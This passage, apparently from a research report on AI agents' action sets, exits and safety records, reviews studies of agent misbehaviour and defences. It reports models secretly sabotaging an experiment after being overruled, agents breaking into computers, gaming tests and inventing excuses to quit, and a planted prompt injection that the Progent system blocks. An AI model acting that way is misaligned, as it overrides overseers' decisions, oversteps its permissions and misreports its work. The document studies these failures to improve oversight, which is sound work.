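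The opposite conclusion is that a sound agent would leave the task undone, however short its list of options. In nearly all of these cases, the agent could have done that. A model in the blackmail scenario could let the shutdown go ahead, and a coding agent could submit correct code that failed the tests. Even Opus 4.6, whose command for aborting did not work, could have spent its remaining turns repeating it. Some of OpenAI's agents read the unauthorized message board, judged that other agents were behaving unethically and declined to join in.

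This principle is right as a standard for how agents should treat outsiders. Having no way to exit the task explains why an agent kept trying, but it does not justify breaking into a stranger's computer. The principle is less useful as a guide to design, partly because refusing can mean several things.

Lynch and colleagues tested this by running a new scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. In the scenario, an agent working on a fictional project at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead has overruled the agent and restricted where it can post, and the experiment is about to run. The agent can still comply or openly refuse.

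Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and openly interfered with it in eight more. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. The restricted menu therefore did not force the models to act secretly. But most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team. A rule only to refuse lets an agent decline to run an experiment, but it does not support stopping other people from running it, because that decision belongs to them.

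The rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and developed this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test.

An agent can also do harm by refusing too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancel the flight, discover that no suitable seat exists, and only then report that they can't complete the request, leaving the user with no flight. An agent needs to recognize an impossible task before it takes an irreversible step, in this case by checking for a seat before cancelling.

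A silent refusal may also leave the underlying fault in place. In *The Troy Moment*, Claude Fable 5.1 never edited a protected test. When its instructions described the boundary in detail, it escalated the problem to a human in all 13 runs without a misleading message. When instructions based on ImpossibleBench told it to stop if it found a flawed test, it escalated in none of seven runs. Its conduct was acceptable in both cases, but only the escalations brought the fault to a person who could repair it. It is therefore worth giving good options even to an agent that would never cheat.

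### Exits on tasks that are merely hard

Agents that can easily stop may abandon tasks they could have finished, especially if training rewards stopping. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for solving a task and 0.3 for stopping. If it maximizes expected reward, it stops whenever its chance of success is below 30%, even on a task it would solve one time in four. If it gets the 0.3 only when the task is impossible, and the chance of that is 10%, the expected reward for stopping falls to 0.03, so the agent keeps working on that task.

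The experiments that added exits found little sign that models overused them. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks as "relatively small". In Gomez's experiment, models solved 50.6% of the problems at baseline and 52.5% with both the channel and the policy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 9.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro escalated in more than half of its runs under the combined conditions, but it solved no fewer problems and its runs with escalation were longer than the others, so it was evidently not using the tool to avoid work.

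Gomez's results are weaker evidence about tasks that are merely hard, because every problem in the runs with an escalation tool had a faulty checker. Gomez also used nine problems with sound checkers, but only at baseline, where the models had no escalation tool. Of the 154 escalation reports, 153 named the real fault, but because there was always a fault to find, the results don't show how often the models would have blamed a sound checker for their own difficulties.

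AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether agents can tell when to act and when to stop. It has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradiction in the request. The agent should act on one task in each pair and decline or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always stopping scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Skill at recognizing when to stop was largely independent of skill at solving tasks, so agents that get better at solving tasks may not get better at knowing when to stop.

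Other evidence suggests that agents often fail to use an exit when they should. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed essential tools from tasks that models had previously solved, and told nine models to signal that they were stopping if a task was not feasible. The share of cases in which models wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. This measure can't detect overuse of the exit, since a model that stopped on every task would get a perfect score.

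Models sometimes invent reasons to quit. Anthropic looked at the training episodes in which Mythos 5 had argued its way around a constraint. In 18.6% of them, the model had invented an excuse to give up, for example by calling a task infeasible, reconsidering, and then declaring it impossible after all. These cases made up only about 0.3% to 0.6% of all its training episodes, but a careless reward for stopping could make them more common.

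Anthropic tries to avoid this in its training on boundaries. It adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic no longer thinks that such tasks were a major cause of Mythos 5's apparent laziness. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These rewards depend on knowing which tasks are impossible, which is easy when the trainers have broken a task on purpose but much harder for tasks like the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

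## Writing the action set down so that others can check it

If an agent has no acceptable way to stop, its designers may not find out until it tries to finish another way. If they had written down its exits, tools and permissions beforehand, someone else could have noticed that a way to stop was missing. Researchers, governments and companies have proposed several kinds of record, which differ in which part of the frame they cover, who writes them and who can check them.

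### A record that changes with the system

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document for any system that keeps learning from feedback, including chatbots. The organization that builds or deploys the system writes it. Among other things, the organization describes:

- the system's states, observations and actions, and its planning horizon (how far ahead it looks)
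- the changes in the world that the system takes into account, and those it leaves out
- the measurements that make up the reward, and "oversight metrics" that people monitor but the system does not optimize
- known failures, the people affected, and how they can contest a decision
- a schedule for revising the report, events that trigger an earlier revision, and a log of every change

The last item distinguishes a Reward Report from a model card, which describes a model at one moment. Users and other affected people can compare successive versions of the report with what they experience. Gilbert and colleagues maintain a public collection of reports that outsiders can add to, and worked on one of them with the designers of Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot.

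Another of their examples is a controller that recommends accelerations to connected cars near a freeway exit in California. The deployment history appears to be invented for illustration, but it shows how such a log might work:

| Date | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The system performs worse than in simulation, so the designers extend the controlled stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres |
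| April 2021 | The controller holds back diesel vehicles, so officials add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics |
| May 2021 | Diesel traffic at the exit has fallen significantly, but officials change nothing |
| June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and officials use the log to trace the problem to the controller |

The log helped officials find the cause, but the warning had already been in it for ten weeks. In April they had added the missing outcome category but gave no one a reason to act on it.

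This report would probably have exposed the car that never merged in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment. One of its oversight metrics is the longest time any vehicle spends in the controlled area, which keeps rising if a car stops on the ramp, even when average speed is high. The report would have helped less with finer control, because it describes the actions as "bounded acceleration recommendations" but gives no step size. An engineer could make the steps four times finer without changing a word of the report. The template has a place to record design details that have a surprisingly strong effect, but a designer would use it only after discovering the effect.

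### Auditing changes in what an agent has access to

A Reward Report centres on the designer's choices, but an agent's surroundings also determine what it can do. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, therefore want auditors to examine a system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to it. They distinguish three sets of capabilities:

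| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute capabilities | Everything the system could do with any affordances | A model in storage could hold a conversation if somebody loaded it |
| Contextual capabilities | What it can do now, with its present affordances | A model without internet access cannot browse the web |
| Reachable capabilities | Contextual capabilities, plus what it could do with affordances it can obtain from here | A model that is bad at arithmetic can browse to an online calculator |

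An agent's reachable actions include the second row and those parts of the third that the agent can get to by itself.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any change that gives a system more affordances, such as releasing it to more people, connecting new tools, training it on live interactions or loosening its guardrails. Auditors inside and outside the company would assess the risks, work through scenarios and test the system. More capable systems would also need more auditing, even if their affordances stayed the same. This last recommendation addresses what went wrong at AISI, where the models improved while their internet access stayed the same.

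The hardest part to audit is the set of reachable capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system connected to the world only through a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If it is capable enough, it might persuade them to give it internet access, so a short list of affordances doesn't prove that a system's reach is limited. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds the example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials, and could use that ability to give itself more resources or wider privileges. An auditor should look first for affordances that can be used to gain others, because even one can make the rest of the list out of date.

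### Rules for organizations that deploy agents

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for organizations that use AI agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following it is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide what to do within that range. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved.

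The distinction is useful because the two need different remedies. An instruction to follow a fixed procedure reduces autonomy, but the agent can still do everything its permissions allow. In advice on one open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt.

Before deploying an agent, organizations are meant to assess its action-space by considering which systems it can access, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the main ways to limit the risk: giving the agent only the tools and data it needs, setting standard procedures, planning how to take it offline if it malfunctions, and giving each agent its own identity.

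One of IMDA's case studies shows such an assessment in practice. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether a person could realistically check each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
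| 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing |

This table is useful largely because a colleague can dispute it. For example, Dayos treats every request in the first tier as fully reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will not undo what the impostor has already read.

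IMDA's approach works less well for "computer use" agents, which operate a computer and browser as a person would. The entry for such an agent's tools might be a single line, but it covers anything a person can do at a keyboard.

Singapore is also expanding outside checks. In *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, Chee (2026) reports that a government test kit released in October examines the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes an accreditation scheme for testing firms, announced the same day.

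The EU AI Act requires technical documentation, a conformity assessment and human oversight for high-risk systems, as *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must write the documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. Regulators can demand to see it, but the public generally cannot.

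Much in the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This is close to a list of declared actions, but it can omit actions the system is able to take. For example, "Repairs software at the user's request" could accurately describe the purpose of an agent that can also delete every file on the machine.

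### Permissions that a program can enforce

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the record of what an agent may do to control the agent directly, which a document alone can't do. The record is a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and a program checks every call against it. If no rule allows a call, the program blocks it and returns an error so that the agent can try something else.

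A fixed list would be too narrow for some tasks and too broad for others, so Progent changes the rules as the work proceeds. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading messages, looking up the account and posting to it. These add new actions, so they need approval.
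3. The agent learns that the account is called "alice". The model restricts posting to that account, and this change takes effect automatically because it only removes actions.
4. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to send the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the language model falls for it and proposes a rule that allows this, the rule would add an action, and the approver can refuse.

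A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, determines whether each policy change adds or removes allowed calls. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. Progent cut the success rate of such attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a human approver would have had little to do.

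Anyone with access to the policy and the log of calls can check whether each call complied, which is more than the other records offer. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on complete and correct rules, and that Progent controls only tool calls, so it does not stop attacks that work through the agent's written answers. The guarantee also depends on who or what approves changes to the policy. If Progent is set to approve every change automatically, the solver provides no protection.

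Tools that run code create a further gap. Suppose one rule lets an agent write files in a project's folder and another lets it run the project's tests. A test is a program, so the agent could write one that deletes a different folder and then run it, and both calls would comply with the policy. To prevent the deletion, somebody has to limit the account's permissions or isolate the machine.

Anthropic now asks organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to take several precautions, and it follows the same practices itself. The scope in each prompt must cover the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each challenge can be solved. During the run, a monitor given the same scope watches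 the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The written scope is both an instruction to the agent and a standard for judging it. These requirements do not apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards. An outsider can check a scope statement only if the tester publishes it.

### Recommendations that training puts out of reach

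None of these records covers the actions a model will actually consider or recommend. A company that uses a commercial model can choose its tools and write its prompt, but the vendor's training has already made some recommendations more likely than others. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much choice this leaves the company.

Suppose a model has to recommend option A or option B, and that with a neutral prompt it recommends B with probability p₀. Another prompt may change this probability to p. Park measures the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

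D(p, p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

The behavioural feasible set contains every p for which D is no greater than a limit κ. The vendor's training fixes κ, and the client can move the model only within that limit. To make the model favour A, the client has to bring p below ½, which is possible only if κ is at least

D(½, p₀) = −½ ln(4p₀(1 − p₀)).

This threshold is 0.51 if the model starts at 90% for B, and 1.61 if it starts at 99%. A client needs more room to reverse a stronger initial preference for B.

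Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it (A) or halt production to find the source (B). In every dilemma, B is the option that vendors' published principles would favour. Park asked each question 50 times with a neutral prompt and 50 times with each of three kinds of pressure towards A: duties to shareholders, looming bankruptcy and competition. A reversal means that B made up at least half of the answers under the neutral prompt but less than half under pressure.

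| Model | Dilemmas in which B led at first | Average share for B in those dilemmas | Average share under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after it | 19 | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most over harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. Park concludes that the choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs a client can make, and that better prompting cannot change this.

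The first conclusion is well supported, at least for these small models, but the second goes too far. Park cannot observe κ and infers it from how the models respond to a few deliberately simple sentences. A detailed prompt with relevant facts might move them further. The count of reversals also exaggerates the contrast between models. GPT-5 mini's average moved by 26 percentage points and the untrained Llama's by only 15, but Llama reversed far more often because it started so close to 50%. Some of its reversals may be due to chance, since a nearly indifferent model can cross 50% without any pressure. Refusing to reverse may simply be good judgement. A human adviser might also insist on stopping the contaminated production line, however worried the shareholders were.

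In a second study, Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. The training changed which groups the model favoured but hardly made it more even-handed, and a list of the model's tools would not show a client either bias. Park therefore recommends that clients run such tests before they delegate decisions and repeat them whenever the vendor updates the model.

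### A one-page record for a coding agent

The following draft combines these ideas for the agent with a file editor and a command line.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Declared actions | Read and write files, run commands, install libraries, ask the user |
| Reachable actions | Whatever the account permits, including editing the tests, changing other projects' folders and running any program the agent writes |
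| Scope | This project's folder only. May the agent edit the tests? *Undecided* |
| Exits | Ask the user, or report that the task cannot be finished |
| What the agent observes | File contents and the output of commands |
| Results it can register | Whether the tests pass. *Not measured:* whether the program does what the user wanted; damage to other projects |
| Assumptions | The tests are correct. The network blocks all downloads. *Confirmed by: nobody yet* |
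| Versions | The model, the harness and the account's permissions, each with a date |
| Author and checker | The developer writes the record, and the machine's administrator checks it |
| Revise when | Any version or network setting changes, or the agent acts outside its scope |

Filling in this page exposes three problems before the agent runs. The agent is allowed to install libraries, but the network blocks downloads. The account can change folders outside the scope. Nobody has decided whether the agent is allowed to rewrite a test, which may be the easiest way to make the program pass.

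A similar page would have had mixed success in the other cases:

| Failure | Would the record have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| AISI's agents used open internet access for more than downloading tools | Probably. The access was wider than the stated scope, and each new model would have prompted a review |
| A robot had no feature for distance to the table | Yes, if somebody who wanted the cup kept low had read the list of features |
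| Claude models had an internet connection that nobody knew about | Only if the blank after "confirmed by" had led someone to test the connection |
| Opus 4.6's command for aborting its task did not work | No. On paper, a broken exit looks the same as a working one |
| One AISI agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used | No. They did not exist when the evaluation began |
| Mythos 5 argued that the people it affected were simulated | No. It formed that belief during the run |

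The record is most useful to checkers when two entries conflict or a required entry is empty. A form with fixed headings helps because it makes some omissions visible as blanks. It won't reveal a possibility that neither the form's author nor its readers have thought of, such as McCarthy's bridge.

Adding more headings does not always help, because each new entry can be wrong or go out of date. Dennis derives conditions under which a designer should stop adding to the specification. For the coding agent, a second page describing individual commands would probably do more harm than good.

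### Does a list of actions tell a checker enough?

That record gives the declared actions on one line, but its entry for reachable actions, "whatever the account permits", doesn't list any. Someone could reasonably object that such a record is worse than none, because a reader who sees four familiar actions may assume the agent can do little else.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) argues that it is better to analyze an agent's capabilities, such as executing code or altering an agent's permissions, than its tools, because a single connection to GitHub, a site for sharing code, can let an agent do several different things. A reviewer who reads "executes code" at least knows that the list of possible actions is open-ended. But the phrase applies equally to an agent on an isolated machine and to one with full access to a company's network.

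Another response is to make the declared list binding, as Progent does. This addresses the objection well when every tool is narrow. For example, if an agent's only tool posts messages to one account, the declared actions are nearly the same as the reachable ones. It fails when a tool can run code, as the example of the tests showed.

A declared list of actions can be useful even if it is badly incomplete, because people can judge what the agent did against it. AISI, for example, could not have counted its agents' out-of-scope actions without a defined scope. But the list does not predict the agent's behaviour, so it helps a monitor or an investigator more than someone deciding whether to deploy the agent.

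For that decision, recording limits is usually better than recording actions. A reviewer can understand a limit such as "this account can write to one folder" or "this machine can contact two addresses", and an administrator can test it. A record for an agent that runs code should therefore give the most space to the limits on the agent's account and network, and to who last tested them.

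## Checking a stated frame against the running system

A record can be false, but some entries are easy to test. If a coding agent's record lists a network block on downloads, the administrator can try to download a file. It is harder to check which parts of a system make decisions, what world model the agent acts on, or whether the designers' world model is good enough to support their safety claims. Researchers have proposed a method for each of these harder checks.

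### Finding decisions by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm will change its prices if it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent on its own. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, most policies learned by reinforcement learning are fixed after training, but training in a different world would have produced different policies.

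The definition leads to an experimental procedure. In Kenton and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it moves in its chosen direction only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. The variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the way it depends on earlier variables. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The procedure then works roughly as follows:

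1. Change one mechanism, hold all the others fixed except one, and see whether that one responds. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Suppose the mechanism of V responds to a change in the mechanism of W. Cut V off from everything it affects. If the response continues, V was not adapting for the sake of its consequences, so discard the link.
3. Restore V's effects and cut W off from everything it affects. If the response stops, W matters only as a means to something else, so discard the link.
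4. For every link that remains, label V a decision and W a utility, meaning something the agent values for itself. Decisions and utilities that share a link belong to the same agent.

At first, going right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of cheese. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, going left becomes better and the mouse switches. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position is only a means to the cheese. The link from the cheese to the choice passes both checks, so the choice is a decision and the cheese is its utility.

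### A decision missing from the diagram

Kenton and colleagues use an actor-critic system to show how the procedure can correct a designer's diagram. The actor picks the action for which the critic predicts the highest reward. That action leads to a new state, which determines the actual reward, and the critic scores lower the further its prediction is from that reward. A designer might reasonably treat the critic's prediction as the only decision and the actor as a mechanical part.

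Suppose the actions are "left" and "right", with predicted rewards of 1 and 0, so the actor picks left. An experimenter reverses the actor's score, so that a high prediction counts against an action, and the actor switches to right. It would still switch if the score had no further effects, but not if its action had no effects. The action is therefore a decision, and the prediction for the chosen action is its utility.

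| Variable | Designer's label | Discovered label |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's predictions | Decision | Critic's decision |
| Action | Chance event | Actor's decision |
| Prediction for the chosen action | Chance event | Actor's utility |
| New state and reward | Chance events | Chance events |
| Accuracy of that prediction | Utility | Critic's utility |

The missing decision matters for safety because a standard analysis of the designer's diagram would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. In that diagram, the critic's decision affects its utility without going through either, but the actor and critic together plainly steer towards high reward. The standard analysis does not apply to the corrected diagram, because it covers only one agent and the diagram has two. It gives the right answer if the diagram treats the whole system as one agent, which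 is also accurate.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposal to reward a content recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. The proposal was supposed to remove any incentive to change people's opinions, but its original diagram did not specify where the user model came from. If engineers build the model from past users' clicks, a change in how content influences people will change the predicted clicks, and training will adapt the recommendations to that change.

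The procedure's guarantee assumes that the experimenter can set every mechanism at will, and that every agent learns of each change and responds optimally. The simplest version can also require many comparisons. The actor-critic system has six variables and six mechanisms. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 132 ordered pairs and, for each pair, 1,024 settings of the other ten, or up to 135,168 comparisons. More efficient methods exist, but they usually need further assumptions.

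The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Suppose the variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct. With all three included, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if they leave out the reading instead. Experiments can therefore correct a label in a record, but they cannot supply a variable that its author left out.

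An experimenter can use the prompt to tell a language model about a change, without retraining it. Anthropic's edited-transcript experiments were loosely of this kind, and they illustrate why the results can be hard to interpret. If a model does not respond to a change, its choices may not depend on the consequences, or it may not be treating the description as true.

### Recovering a world model from choices

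Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's choices reveal how its world works, provided the agent is good enough at goals with many stages. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state and never chooses at random.
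- For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who can give the agent goals and see its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The procedure amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability 0.7. The questioner gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then pick up the cup at most k times in ten attempts, or press a red button and then pick it up more than k times. The robot has to make a genuine attempt each time, so it should press the button for the more likely result.

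| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect agent switches to green at k = 7. Subtracting a half from 7 and dividing by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. If δ is 0.5, the agent may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.55 to 0.75. The questioner only needs to see which button the robot presses first, and can stop the robot before it touches the cup.

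For a goal with ten attempts, which has 21 stages, the theorem limits a perfect agent's error to about 0.145. With 100 attempts, the limit falls to 0.046. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same limit with 1,000 attempts. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model to maintain that fraction of the best possible success rate on very long goals.

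The result is weaker for rare events. If the gripper crushes the cup 1% of the time, the limit with 100 attempts is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore have little information about rare accidents, which are often what safety checks are meant to find. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at one-step goals. Such an agent has to pick the best action, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that action is to work.

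### What the experiment recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table shows the average error over ten agents.

| Random steps in training | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
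|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training greatly reduced the error, but using goals deeper than 50 helped little, presumably because the agents' own knowledge now limited accuracy. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about these agents, yet the method still worked fairly well. The agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent's choices. Only the theorem supports the claim that agents without an explicit model must still have an implicit one.

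The main theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world, so the recovered probabilities are close to the real ones. Richens and colleagues also describe a version for an agent that pursues goals nearly optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, which can be compared with the designer's record. If the designer has written that the gripper works 90% of the time, an agent that shares this belief should switch buttons at k = 9. If it switches at 7, it is acting on a different model.

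Transition probabilities also leave out some causal knowledge. If a warning light and a siren always come on together, an agent can plan well without knowing which one controls the other, until somebody disconnects the light. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) recovers such knowledge from changes in an agent's policy under interventions, so it needs experiments as well as questions.

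### Putting the questions to a language model

To use the procedure on a language model, somebody would have to reduce the model's surroundings to a manageable list of states and actions. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For 100 attempts, a questioner who repeatedly halves the range of possible switching points needs about seven questions per combination, or roughly 14,000 in all. A real software project has far more states.

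Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, which the original theorem does not allow. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and are competent only on average. For these agents, the questioner records how often the agent chooses each option. But a coding agent that has opened only a few files does not observe the whole state, and Richens and colleagues leave open what such an agent must know.

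The model must also understand goals with dozens of stages and treat the questions as real choices. When asked, Mythos 5 said that an attack was out of scope, but then continued it. A model might likewise choose one button in an artificial test but act on a different assumption during a task. To avoid this, the questions would have to closely resemble ordinary work, which is hard when each one refers to 100 attempts at the same action.

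### Proving safety in a written world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods in which designers write their world model down and prove claims about it. These methods have three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
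- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the world model might cover the road and other drivers, and the specification might limit the chance of a collision. The verifier checks only the consequences of the controller's actions, so it does not need an explanation of how the controller works. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide this level of assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

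The proof is only as good as the world model, so somebody has to check the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system | There is no model to check |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Compare its predictions with events |
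| 2 | A learned source of causal models | Test whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with AI's help | Human experts in the subject audit them in full |
| 4 | A model of real phenomena derived from physical laws | Prove formally that it is a sound simplification of those laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | There is no model to check |

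Only level 3 depends on a full audit by human experts. Level 4 still needs experts, though, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells as well as physical laws. Somebody has to measure those facts and enter them correctly.

### Can anyone validate the model?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, for example because small differences can grow into large ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, supports part of this concern. Yu concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors in observation, memory, planning or control can still lead to unsafe decisions.

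The defenders first reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But with ε at 0.1%, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%, and raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Someone also has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, which the critics consider impossible.

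People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. As with the infra-Bayesian agent, a wider set makes the system more cautious, and if the set let pedestrians do anything, a car might have to stay parked to meet the requirement.

Another reply is that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this some support. But an agent's model may be accurate about what it needs for its goal and wrong about the people it affects. Mythos 5, for example, published harmful software while it held that the systems it affected were simulated. An agent can therefore do real harm with a false world model, though perhaps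 not on the scale Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind.

Their final reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model makes them explicit. This is correct. For example, a self-driving car's million safe miles are weak evidence that it will be safe next year if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that they are accurate enough to justify the word "guaranteed".

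*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents keep refining their models while a program checks them, and cites methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from what the agent has experienced. These methods would help estimate ε in familiar situations, but they provide little information about situations the agent has never met.

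### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially led. The original aim was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

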